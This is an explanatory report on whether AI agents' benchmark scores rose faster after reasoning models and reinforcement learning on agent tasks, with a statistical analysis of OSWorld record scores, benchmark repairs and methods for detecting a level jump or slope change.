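# Did AI agents' benchmark scores rise faster after reasoning models and reinforcement learning on agent tasks?

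## What changed in late 2024 and 2025, and what is being compared

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a web browser, a desktop or a database. At each step it takes an action, such as clicking, typing, searching or editing a record, then reads the result before producing the next action. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a check for success. The score is usually the share of tasks the agent passes.

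In September 2024 AI companies began to release models trained to reason at length before answering, and in 2025 they trained models directly on browsing, computer-use and tool-use tasks. Scores on agent benchmarks rose quickly over this period, but they had also been rising before it. The dispute is over whether scores began to rise faster and, if so, whether the new training was the cause.

### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

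An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code that connect the model to the world. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical loop for desktop work. The scaffold sends the model an instruction and a view of the screen, and the model replies with a command, such as a click at specific pixel coordinates. A virtual machine carries out the command, and the scaffold sends back the new screen. The loop repeats until the model issues a "done" or "fail" command or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in *OSWorld*. Xie and colleagues also had to decide how much history to give the model (the last three observations and actions) and whether to provide the screen as an image, a text listing of buttons and fields, or both.

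Choices like these affect scores, so a benchmark score reflects both the model and its scaffold. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) gives the new Sonnet model an OSWorld score of 14.9%, and 22.0% when it was allowed more steps per task.

OSWorld contains 369 tasks on a real Linux desktop. In one task, the agent gets a spreadsheet with a column of names, some repeated, and has to put the unique names into a second column in their original order. For office tasks like this, a script compares the agent's final file with a reference file or checks particular properties, so the agent may use a formula, a menu or plain typing. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for instance because the user asks for a feature that does not exist, and the agent passes these only by declaring failure.

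Website tasks are similar but take place in a browser. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store's back office, so that the sites would stay the same between tests. They wrote 812 tasks for these sites. In one, the agent must fill in the shop's "contact us" form to request a refund for a phone screen protector that broke after three days, giving the order number and product code. *Symbiotic Cooperation for Web Agents* (2025) includes a run in which the agent opens the contact page, writes a polite message with the order number, says it does not have the product code, and stops.

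The program that checks such a form is cruder than a human reader. *AgentOccam* (2024) reproduces more than one version of the program for a nearly identical refund task. The program looks in the text box for required strings, including "refund", the order number and the price. One version requires the exact words "it broke after three days of use", while another accepts "broke" and "three days of use" separately. An agent that wrote "it broke after only three days of use" would fail the first version and pass the second. A small fix to a benchmark can therefore raise an agent's score even if the agent hasn't changed.

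The best-known test of finding obscure facts on the open web is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 1,266 questions, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025) reports that an agent may have to go through tens or even hundreds of websites to answer one. An invented example is: which small museum, founded in the 1970s by a retired ship's engineer, later lost its roof in a storm? A grader can check the museum's name at a glance, but finding it could take hours. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the benchmark's makers confirmed that existing models, including an early version of OpenAI's own research agent, could not solve the questions. Any trend line for BrowseComp therefore starts low by design.

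*τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service, with no screen to look at. It gives the agent a set of database functions and a written company policy, and a second language model plays the customer. In one retail task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can have only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to look up the order, tell her the two amounts (54.04 and 41.64), and then call the function that returns the bottle and refunds her credit card.

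The agent passes if its messages contain both numbers and the final database matches the one correct end state. Yao and colleagues concede that this is necessary but perhaps not sufficient for good service, because an agent could pass without asking for the confirmation that the policy requires. *J-tau* (2026) reports that, even after revision, the benchmark contains some tasks that are unsolvable or have no single right outcome.

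These differences are useful because better visual perception should help a model a good deal on OSWorld but hardly at all on τ-bench, which doesn't require finding buttons on a screen.

### Reasoning models and agentic reinforcement learning

Earlier chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o started answering straight away, though users could get them to write out intermediate steps by adding "think step by step" to a request. OpenAI trained its first reasoning models to work through such steps without that prompt. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, by the software developer Simon Willison, suggests thinking of these models as a specialized extension of the prompting trick.

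The method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of attempts that earned a reward more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that its o1 model learned this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one was failing. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each.

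OpenAI found that o1's accuracy improved with more reinforcement learning and with more computation while answering, known as test-time compute. Test-time compute complicates comparisons between old and new systems, because a reasoning model's higher score may come partly from using more computation per answer.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics or self-contained coding problems, the model gets the whole problem at the start and writes a solution, which a program checks against a known answer or a set of tests. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model practises in an environment that responds to its actions, so its early actions determine what it sees later. After a wrong click, for example, the model has to recognize that it is on the wrong page and go back. The reward may arrive only after dozens of steps.

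OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that its web-research agent learned skills including searching, clicking, scrolling, interpreting files and running Python code through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Another model graded the results, using correct answers where these existed and marking schemes for open-ended reports. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an agent that operates a browser by mouse and keyboard. According to the card, supervised learning, meaning training on prepared examples, taught the model to read screens and click accurately. Reinforcement learning then added reasoning, error correction and the ability to adapt to unexpected events.

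The Decoder traces OpenAI's computer-use work back to *World of Bits*, a 2017 paper that applied reinforcement learning to web tasks and found a large gap between agents and humans. The newer attempts started from language models that could already read a page and follow an instruction.

### The dates

- September 12, 2024: OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public reasoning model.
- October 22, 2024: Anthropic opened "computer use" to developers as a public beta, along with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes training on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without access to the internet. It does not mention reinforcement learning.
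- January 23, 2025: OpenAI launched Operator, which OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) presents as an agent with its own browser. The model behind it combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning.
- February 2, 2025: OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) states that the company trained it on browser and Python tasks with the same reinforcement learning methods as o1. It ran on a version of o3, the next major reasoning model.
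- April 16, 2025: OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, general-purpose models that it had trained by reinforcement learning to use tools and to reason about when to use them.
- July 17, 2025: OpenAI merged Operator into a product called ChatGPT agent, which also gave deep research a visual browser.

By the spring of 2025, agentic training had spread from specialized products into OpenAI's general models. OpenAI then moved Operator, one of those products, from a model based on GPT-4o to one based on o3. OpenAI also kept changing the scaffold. In February 2026, for example, it let deep research connect to outside apps and restrict its searches to trusted sites, which changed the tools around the model whether or not the model itself changed.

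These dates do not mark a clean before and after. The October 2024 Claude model raised the best screenshot-only score on OSWorld from 7.8% to 14.9%. In its announcement, Anthropic distinguished the model from "reasoning models like OpenAI o1-preview", which the model outscored on a benchmark of software repairs. So part of the early rise came from training that Anthropic described only in outline, in a model it did not class as a reasoning model. Operator also brought several changes at once. It is safer to treat the transition as a period from September 2024 through 2025, and to be wary of any result that depends on picking a particular day within it.

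### Four claims

"Agents improved faster after reasoning models and reinforcement learning" sounds like one statement. It contains at least four, and each could be true or false separately:

1. Scores jumped. At some point in the transition, the best score that any released system had reached on a benchmark (the frontier score) rose by an unusual amount.
2. The rate of gain rose and stayed higher.
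3. This held across benchmarks, and not just on one or two of them.
4. Reasoning and reinforcement learning caused it.

Suppose the frontier score on a benchmark had been gaining 10 points a year. In a level jump, one new release adds 20 points, and the score then goes back to gaining 10 a year. In a slope change, the yearly gain rises to 25 points and stays there. After one year, the total gain is 30 points with the jump and 25 with the slope change, so an observer would struggle to tell them apart and might misjudge which was more important. After three years, the totals are 50 and 75.

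The best system that Xie and colleagues tested on OSWorld in 2024 passed 12.24% of the tasks. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported 38.1% for the model behind Operator. This looks like a jump, although the two systems used different scaffolds, and it is compatible with either account of what came next.

There are plausible mechanisms for both a one-time jump in scores and a lasting increase in how fast they rise. Anthropic found that training its model to count pixels accurately was critical, because without that skill the model had trouble giving mouse commands. A model that cannot place the cursor will fail most desktop tasks, and learning to place it makes many of them possible together, but that gain cannot be repeated. A lasting increase needs a continuing source of improvement. The best early evidence of one is OpenAI's report that it put another order of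 magnitude of computation into both training and reasoning for o3 and still saw clear gains.

The claim that agent scores accelerated broadly could be false even if desktop scores clearly accelerated, because counting pixels does not help an agent that handles refunds through database functions. BrowseComp was released in the middle of the transition, so it has no earlier trend to compare with unless someone runs older models on it.

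Causation is the hardest of the four to establish. Better vision, stronger underlying models, improved scaffolds, larger step budgets and corrected tasks could all raise scores, and most of these were changing in the same months, so timing alone cannot separate their effects.

Forecasters need to know which of the claims hold because the answers lead to very different dates. If the frontier score on a benchmark is 40%, it will reach 80% in four years at 10 points a year, but in less than two at 25 points a year. This is only a rough guide, since progress slows as scores near a ceiling. Mistaking a single jump for a new rate would lead forecasters to expect capable agents much too early, and the opposite mistake would lead them to expect agents too late. If the acceleration was confined to desktop tasks, it is a poor basis for predicting progress on customer service tasks. How long any faster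 pace can last depends on its cause. If reinforcement learning was responsible, the limit is how much further companies can scale the training, whereas gains from longer runs depend more on what users are willing to pay per task.

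## Choosing a scale and a test for acceleration

Testing whether scores rose faster requires choosing how to measure a gain and what shape of curve to fit. A careless choice of either can make scores appear to accelerate when they didn't, or hide a real acceleration.

### Percentage points and log-odds

The obvious unit is percentage points per year. It is easy to read and shows what most users want to know, which is how many more tasks an agent will finish next year. But scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so gains have to be small near both ends. An agent that passes 97% of a benchmark can gain only 3 more points, however much it improves.

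Log-odds have no floor or ceiling. For a success rate p, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p)),

the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Lower scores have negative log-odds and higher scores positive ones. Adding a fixed amount of log-odds multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor.

Suppose the best agent on an invented benchmark starts at 12% and gains exactly 1.4 log-odds every year, so that its odds of success roughly quadruple each year. (The gains in the table come from unrounded scores.)

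| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.99 | 12% | |
| 1 | −0.59 | 36% | 24 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 69% | 34 |
| 3 | 2.21 | 90% | 21 |

The odds improved by the same factor every year, but an analyst who measured progress in percentage points would report a speedup of about 40% after two years and a slowdown a year later. The score's rate of change equals its rate in log-odds multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. This multiplier is largest when the score is 50%. At 1.4 log-odds a year, a score rises by about 15 percentage points a year when it is at 12%, 35 at 50%, and 13 at 90%.

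The best screenshot-only score on OSWorld was 14.9% in October 2024. From there, steady progress in log-odds would look like accelerating gains in percentage points until the score passed 50%. Faster gains in points are therefore weak evidence of faster underlying progress below 50%, and much better evidence above it.

### Where log-odds mislead

Equal steps in log-odds correspond to equal steps in ability only if the log-odds of passing a task equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, all tasks are about equally hard, and all are solvable. Real benchmarks often don't meet these conditions.

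Broken tasks lower the ceiling, the highest score an agent can reach. If 15% of the tasks in the example above were unsolvable, the scores would be 10, 30, 59 and 77%. The yearly gains would shrink from 1.3 log-odds to 1.2 and then 0.8, although the agent was improving steadily on the tasks that work. Rescaling the scores before converting them to log-odds corrects for this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a curve-fitting study by a research group that tracks AI progress, rescales scores on one benchmark by subtracting the score that guessing would earn and dividing by the difference between the ceiling and that guessing score. For scores near the ceiling, the result depends heavily on the analyst's estimate of the ceiling. A score of 77% becomes 91% with a ceiling of 85%, but 96% with a ceiling of 80%.

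Uneven difficulty can even produce a false acceleration in log-odds. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, with six log-odds between them, and an agent improves by a steady 1.4 log-odds a year on every task. When it passes 94% of the easy tasks and 4% of the hard ones, its total score is 49%. Over the next three years its score rises to 56%, 69% and 85%, which are yearly gains of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 log-odds. The yearly gain more than triples, even though the agent improves at a constant rate, because at first it has few easy tasks left to gain and most of the hard ones are still too difficult for it.

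*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends looking at tasks of different difficulty separately before calling a rise sudden. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI's study estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Both methods need results for individual tasks, which companies seldom include in launch announcements.

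Long tasks raise a different problem, because an agent usually passes only if it gets every important step right. If an agent's error rate per step starts at 10% and halves each year, its yearly scores on a 20-step task would be 12, 36, 60 and 78%. The gains between those scores shrink from 1.4 log-odds to 1.0 and then 0.8, so the agent appears to be slowing down even though its error rate per step, also a sensible measure, is improving steadily. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Schaeffer and colleagues made a related argument in 2023 about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. The jumps showed up in all-or-nothing measures such as exact-match accuracy, while smoother measures of the same models improved gradually.

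Log-odds correct for the floor and the ceiling, but they don't measure ability itself. An acceleration that appears in both points and log-odds, and among both easy and hard tasks, is much more credible than one that appears on a single scale.

### Telling a level jump from a slope change

Two more invented benchmarks, A and B, have one score a year. The frontier score on both rises by 0.5 log-odds a year up to year 3. On A, a new release then adds a one-off 1.5 log-odds, after which the old rate resumes. On B, the rate instead rises to 1.25 log-odds a year and stays there.

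| Year | A (level jump) | B (slope change) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 38% | 38% |
| 4 | 82% | 68% |
| 5 | 88% | 88% |
| 6 | 92% | 96% |

The scores are equal in year 5, and in year 6 they differ by only 4 points because both are close to the ceiling. Only the score in year 4 clearly separates the two histories, so if nobody tested an agent that year, it would be very hard to tell which one happened.

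A single straight line through years 0 to 5 rises by 0.84 log-odds a year on A and 0.78 on B. These slopes are nearly the same even though the two benchmarks have different histories, and scores on neither benchmark ever rose at that rate.

Allowing the line to bend once does not fix this if the two pieces have to meet. On A, the best-fitting bent line rises by 0.5 log-odds a year before the bend and 1.25 after it, the same rates as B. It bends at about year 2.7, before the release that caused the jump, because it has to steepen early to reach the higher level in time. The analyst would wrongly conclude that progress had become two and a half times as fast and that the release came too late to be the cause.

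Medicine and education have a standard equation for a series that some event interrupts, and it keeps the two effects apart. In the form that *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* applies to 190 published series, it is

y = b₀ + b₁t + b₂D + b₃D(t − T) + error.

Here y is the log-odds of the score at time t, T is the date of the event, and D is 0 before the event and 1 after it. b₁ is the rate of progress before the event, b₂ is the level jump, and b₃ is the slope change. The equation gives a jump of 1.5 and a slope change of 0 on benchmark A, and it gives a jump of 0 and a slope change of 0.75 on benchmark B.

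The drawback is that the analyst has to estimate four numbers, often from very few scores. Van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024), in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, give two time points on each side of the event as the bare minimum, and cite rules of thumb of six, eight or twelve. They had test results for about 42,600 Dutch pupils around the COVID school closures, but only three tests after the first closure. The basic equation gave a slope change of −7.3. When they added a term for learning that naturally slows with age, the estimate became +24.8. The large sample of pupils did not prevent this because there were too few test dates.

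In their simulations, too, the power to detect a jump depended mostly on the sample size, while the power to detect a slope change depended mostly on the number of time points. By analogy, having more tasks in a benchmark makes it easier to establish that a release raised scores, but establishing that scores are rising at a new rate requires more releases.

### Choosing the breakpoint

An analyst can fix the breakpoint in advance from a known event, such as the release of o1-preview in September 2024, or search the scores for the date that gives the best fit. Fixing the date makes the test cleaner, but the date may be wrong. For example, OpenAI's first agents trained by reinforcement learning to use a browser came out in early 2025, so they could not have caused a change in scores in September 2024.

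Searching avoids that guess but makes a false positive more likely. If an analyst tested 20 dates at the usual 5% threshold and the tests were independent, a series with no break would show at least one "significant" break 64% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, though still well above 5%.

In his lecture notes *Structural Breaks* (2012), the economist Bruce Hansen searched about 200 quarterly observations of US economic growth for a change in how growth behaves. According to the usual large-sample tables, which already allow for the search, a break that large had a 0.8% chance of arising by accident. When he ran the same search on simulated data with no break, the chance was 10.6%. Hansen warns that tests that search for a break find far too many in small samples, and an agent benchmark usually has closer to ten frontier scores than 200.

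An information criterion is one guard against this. It rewards a curve for fitting closely and charges it for each number the analyst had to estimate. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For a least-squares fit,

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln(n),

where n is the number of scores, RSS is the sum of the squared misses and k is the number of estimated quantities. The curve with the lower value wins.

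Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the BIC to test for a bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI had 17 record-setting scores, tried 5,000 candidate dates for a single bend, and required the two pieces of the trend to meet there. The bend added two estimated quantities, which raised the BIC penalty by 2 × ln(17), or about 5.7. The fit improved by more than that, so the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. The best-fitting date was April 8, 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

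Taken literally, that interval excludes the September release of the first reasoning model. But the interval may be too early because, as benchmark A shows, fitting two connected lines places the bend too early if scores actually jumped. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI instead fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, without requiring them to meet. At the release of the first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models is almost 5 index points above the other. Extended backwards, the lines cross in about February 2024, months before any reasoning model was public.

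The trend could still have bent earlier. The best non-reasoning score barely moved in the year after GPT-4, then rose by 11 index points the next year. A single straight line fitted to those models does not show this change. The BIC alone cannot establish whether the bend is real, because it ranks only the curves the analyst enters, and the April comparison did not include a curve with a jump.

A stricter test is to predict scores that were not used to fit the curve. The analyst fits each candidate curve to the early scores, predicts the later ones, then adds one more score to the early set and repeats. Epoch AI's curve-fitting study ranks its candidates this way, mainly by their errors over the following six months. On benchmark A, a bent line and a jump both fit the scores through year 4 perfectly. The bent line implies a new rate of 2.0 log-odds a year and predicts 97% for year 5, while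 the jump predicts 88%, the actual score. This test works only if enough releases follow the break, so there is good reason to revisit conclusions that analysts reached in early 2025.

### How much of a score is noise

Even a perfect choice of curve cannot rescue scores that are too noisy. A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the tasks its makers could have written, and an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a pass rate p on n independent tasks as

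√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score near 50%, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points on 361 tasks, 7 on 50 tasks and 10 on 26 tasks. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that in each direction.

This noise also makes a slope fitted to the scores uncertain. The table below gives the 95% margin of error on the yearly rate for three hypothetical scores near 50%, spaced evenly over one year. The last column gives the margin on the change in rate between two such years, one before an event and one after it.

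| Tasks | Standard error of one score | Margin on the yearly rate | Margin on the change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 361 | 2.6 points | ±7 points | ±10 points |
| 50 | 7 points | ±20 points | ±28 points |
| 26 | 10 points | ±27 points | ±38 points |

A rise from 10 to 25 points a year would therefore be distinguishable from noise on 361 tasks but not on 50. A fourth score, half a year later, narrows the margin of error on the yearly rate to about 5, 12 and 17 points.

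These margins are optimistic because they assume that progress follows a straight line and that sampling is the only source of scatter, whereas scaffolds and step limits also differ between releases. An analyst could estimate the scatter from the scores themselves, but so few scores give a very imprecise estimate. With three scores, the 95% multiplier on the standard error of the slope is 12.7 instead of 1.96, and with four it is 4.3.

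Standard errors calculated separately for each model can also overstate the uncertainty in a comparison. Different models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones, so part of the error cancels when an analyst compares them. Miller recommends calculating the difference task by task. If two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 30% smaller than if the results were treated as independent. Like accounting for task difficulty, this requires task-level results.

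Very small benchmarks and very low scores need a different formula. The formula above gives a standard error of zero for an agent that passes 0 of 26 tasks, which wrongly implies that its true pass rate is certain to be zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that 95% intervals calculated the usual way contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for 0 out of 26 runs from 0 to about 13%. Log-odds are also undefined at 0% and 100%, so a common fix is to add half a success and half a failure before calculating them.

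An agent's score can vary between runs even when the tasks stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the models to their least random mode did not remove the gap. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Newer agents' scores can vary just as much. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of program optimization, the top agent scored 34.6, 32.7 and 40.2% in three rounds.

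Run-to-run noise also pushes frontier scores upward, because a frontier score is the highest of several. If ten equally good agents each had a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, their highest score would average about 2.3 points above their true level. A year with many releases can therefore raise the record slightly even if the new agents are no better than earlier ones.

### A procedure for each benchmark

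1. Take one version of the benchmark and list its dated scores, with the number of tasks, the scaffold and the step limit. Mark the scores that set a record. Treat revised versions as separate series.
2. Rescale for tasks that are known to be broken, convert the scores to log-odds, and keep the percentage points alongside.
3. Attach a sampling error to every score, and use a Wilson interval where the benchmark is small or the score is near 0% or 100%.
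4. Put the break at September 2024, before looking at the scores. Repeat with January 2025, when OpenAI released its first browsing agent. If a search suggests another date, run the same search on simulated series that have no break.
5. With at least three record scores on each side, estimate the level jump and the slope change separately. Compare the result with a straight line, a jump alone and a bend alone, using the BIC and predictions of later scores. With fewer scores, report the average rate on each side and leave the slope change undecided.
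6. Accept a slope change only if it exceeds its margin of error in log-odds, appears with both break dates, and survives the removal of any single score.

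## Desktop computer use: the OSWorld scores

OSWorld is a good first test of the acceleration claim because it has a score from before the first reasoning model, and developers kept reporting scores until agents had few tasks left to pass. The record rose about twice as fast in 2025 as in 2024 in percentage points, but the rate hardly changed in log-odds. The 2024 rate also depends on which of several reasonable scores an analyst picks.

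### The benchmark and its 2024 baseline

OSWorld's 369 tasks run on Ubuntu Linux; 268 use a single application and 101 need several. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive, and their setup often breaks when the network address changes, so Xie and colleagues allow testers to leave them out. Many later scores therefore cover 361 tasks.

For a human baseline, Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt every task with software that was new to them. The students passed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. Some of their failures probably reflect unclear instructions or unfamiliar programs, so 72% is a reference point rather than the maximum possible score.

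GPT-4 set the April 2024 record of 12.24% using the accessibility tree, a text listing of what is on the screen. No model scored above 5.8% using screenshots alone.

GPT-4 passed about a quarter of the tasks in the browser, media player and email program, but under 4% of the office tasks and 3% of those that spanned several applications. The students scored between 70 and 75% in every category. Difficulty therefore varied much more between categories for agents than for people, and this unevenness can make steady improvement look like acceleration, even in log-odds.

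### Record scores from April 2024 to late 2026

The table lists record scores for models tested by their developers, starting from the 2024 baseline. The October 2024 and January 2025 figures come from the Anthropic and OpenAI announcements. The later ones come from Steel's OSWorld leaderboard, which collects them from the developers' launch pages and technical reports. "Verified" is the benchmark as revised in July 2025, and a dash means the leaderboard lists no step limit.

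| Date | Model | Score | Version | Step limit | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | Original | 15 | Xie and colleagues', text listing of the screen |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 22.0% | Original | Extended | Anthropic's, screenshots |
| Jan 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% | Original | OpenAI's own | OpenAI's, screenshots |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | Verified | 100 | Official framework, average of four runs |
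| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | Verified | – | Anthropic's |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | Verified | – | Anthropic's |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Verified | – | OpenAI's |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 79.6% | Verified | – | Anthropic's, before revision |
| Retest | Claude Mythos Preview | 85.4% | Verified | 100 | Anthropic's, revised, average of five runs |
| By Sep 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | Verified | – | Alibaba's |

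Mythos Preview was a borderline case of a released system because Anthropic released it to a strictly limited group in early April 2026 (*Behold Mythos!*). The public could use a comparable model by June, when R&D World (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%.

Several systems that the table omits reached high scores earlier. In July 2025 the CoACT-1 framework completed 60.8% of the revised tasks, two months before Sonnet 4.5 completed 61.4%. In October 2025 TheAGI Company reported 76.3% for its OSAgent, which no large laboratory matched until April 2026. *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026) reports that an agent framework from the Zhejiang company 实在智能 topped the leaderboard in August 2026 with 90.2%.

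Frameworks can raise a model's score so much that mixing results with and without them makes the trend hard to interpret. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark, reports that OpenAI's o3 scored at most 23.0% by itself and 56.0% inside a framework called Agent S2.5. OSAgent's developers trained it by reinforcement learning on OSWorld's own virtual machines, so its score shows what such training can do on this benchmark but is weaker evidence about other desktop work.

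Including these systems would change when the record rose more than how fast it rose overall. The record would rise by about 2.3 log-odds a year from January to October 2025, then by about 0.4 a year until April 2026. The average over the whole period is 1.5 a year with or without them.

### Rates of gain

These rates use the release dates of the models in the table and Mythos Preview's score from before Anthropic revised its test software.

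| Period | Scores | Points per year | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr to Oct 2024 | 12.2% to 22.0% | 18 | 1.3 |
| Oct 2024 to Jan 2025 | 22.0% to 38.1% | 63 | 3.1 |
| Jan to Sep 2025 | 38.1% to 61.4% | 34 | 1.4 |
| Sep 2025 to Apr 2026 | 61.4% to 79.6% | 35 | 1.7 |

Measured in percentage points, scores rose nearly twice as fast as before and kept that pace. Most of the speedup disappears in log-odds, because scores in 2025 were near the middle of the scale. The rest came in a burst between October 2024 and January 2025. At the earlier rate, the record would have reached 28% by January, about 10 points below the actual score.

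A single straight line in log-odds fits the scores well. The least-squares line through the eight scores from April 2024 to April 2026 rises by 1.65 log-odds a year and is within about 1 percentage point of every score from September 2025 on. Its largest errors are in the two months that matter most for the transition, October 2024, where it is 3 points too high, and January 2025, where it is 4.5 points too low.

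Those two misses are enough for the BIC to prefer a jump:

| Curve, with any break in January 2025 | Result | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.65 log-odds a year throughout | −33 |
| Bend only | 1.8 a year before, 1.6 after | −32 |
| Jump only | Jump of 0.36, then the same 1.5 a year | −42 |
| Jump and new rate | 1.3 a year before, 1.5 after | −42 |

The lower values favour a jump in the level of scores, and also allowing the rate of progress to change brings no further improvement. A change in rate without a jump would mean that progress slowed slightly.

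However, the jump is uncertain. OpenAI's launch score of 38.1% used a different step budget from later tests of the same agent, which scored 32.6% at 50 steps. Using the 50-step score shrinks the estimated jump from 0.36 log-odds to 0.08. Sampling error alone is also large enough to matter. Extending the line through the first two scores to January 2025 gives a gap of 0.44 log-odds, with a 95% margin of about 0.45 if each score is an independent sample of tasks.

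### How much the early scores can bear

The early rate is calculated from only two scores, and each has two reasonable candidates. The April 2024 figure could be the 12.2% that GPT-4 reached with a text listing of the screen, or the 5.8% that the best model reached from screenshots. The October 2024 figure could be Claude's 22.0% with extra steps or its 14.9% without them.

| April 2024 score | October 2024 score | Log-odds per year |
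|---|---|---|
| 12.2%, any input | 22.0%, extra steps | 1.3 |
| 12.2%, any input | 14.9% | 0.4 |
| 5.8%, screenshots only | 14.9% | 2.0 |
| 5.8%, screenshots only | 22.0%, extra steps | 2.9 |

Progress from January to September 2025 was 1.4 log-odds a year. Depending on which of these choices sets the earlier rate, progress more than tripled, halved, or did something in between. The third row is the closest match in method, since both models worked from screenshots and neither had the extended step budget, and it suggests a slowdown. But its first score comes from general models and its second from a model that Anthropic had trained to use a computer. Much of the gain between them may therefore have been the one-off benefit of learning to place the cursor.

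In 2024 it was already good practice to compare OSWorld scores only between agents given the same inputs. *Agent S* (October 2024) introduced a framework that gave GPT-4o both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, and used only OSWorld results with the same inputs as baselines. This is rarely possible when comparing scores over a long period, because the developers with the best scores stopped using the accessibility tree.

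Even once the scores to compare are chosen, the sampling error is too large to tell whether progress sped up or slowed down. The 95% margin of error is about 0.75 log-odds a year for the April to October 2024 rate and about 0.44 for the January to September 2025 rate. The two rates differ by 0.07, give or take 0.9, so even a large change in either direction could have gone undetected.

Estimating a change in slope requires at least three record scores before the break. OSWorld has only one before September 2024, which gives no earlier rate, and two before January 2025, so we can't tell from OSWorld whether scores rose faster after either date. The scores do rule out one strong version of the claim, that the record was rising by 1.3 log-odds a year and then doubled its pace from January 2025. At that pace, it would have reached about 93% by April 2026, well above even the score on Anthropic's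 revised software.

### Repairs to the tasks

The OSWorld version changed in July 2025, between the January and September scores. XLANG Lab had collected about 300 problem reports from AI companies and others, and a team of about ten spent roughly two months on repairs.

Some tasks had been failing before the agent did anything. One requires the agent to paste a picture at the cursor. The setup program placed the cursor on the ninth line of a document by pressing the down arrow eight times, which worked only if the word processor had finished loading. In other cases the grader was too narrow. For example, it treated changing the background of the VS Code editor as impossible, although an agent could do it by installing an extension. The team also replaced some websites that blocked automated visitors, accepted more alternative answers, and gave partial scores for some documents that had been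 graded only pass or fail.

XLANG Lab and Epoch AI differ on how much the tasks changed. XLANG Lab says it mostly altered the graders, to keep scores continuous, and edited instructions only when it had to. Epoch AI, which reviewed the benchmark task by task, reports that the July release updated most instructions as well as the graders, and that the team has since changed about another 10% of instructions. By either account, later agents took a somewhat different test under much the same name.

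Repairs like these usually steepen the trend, because fixing a task helps only agents that are able to do it, so stronger agents gain more. GPT-4o, a weak agent, scored 5.0% from screenshots in 2024 and about 5% when XLANG Lab reran it in 2025, so the repairs made no visible difference to its score. Suppose the repairs raised the share of tasks that an agent could possibly pass from 85% to 95%. Sonnet 4.5's 61.4% would then have been about 55% on the old version, and the rate of improvement from January to September 2025 would fall from 1.4 to 1.0 log-odds a year. The 10-point increase is hypothetical, but it is well within the plausible range given the number of reported problems.

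### Changes to the test software

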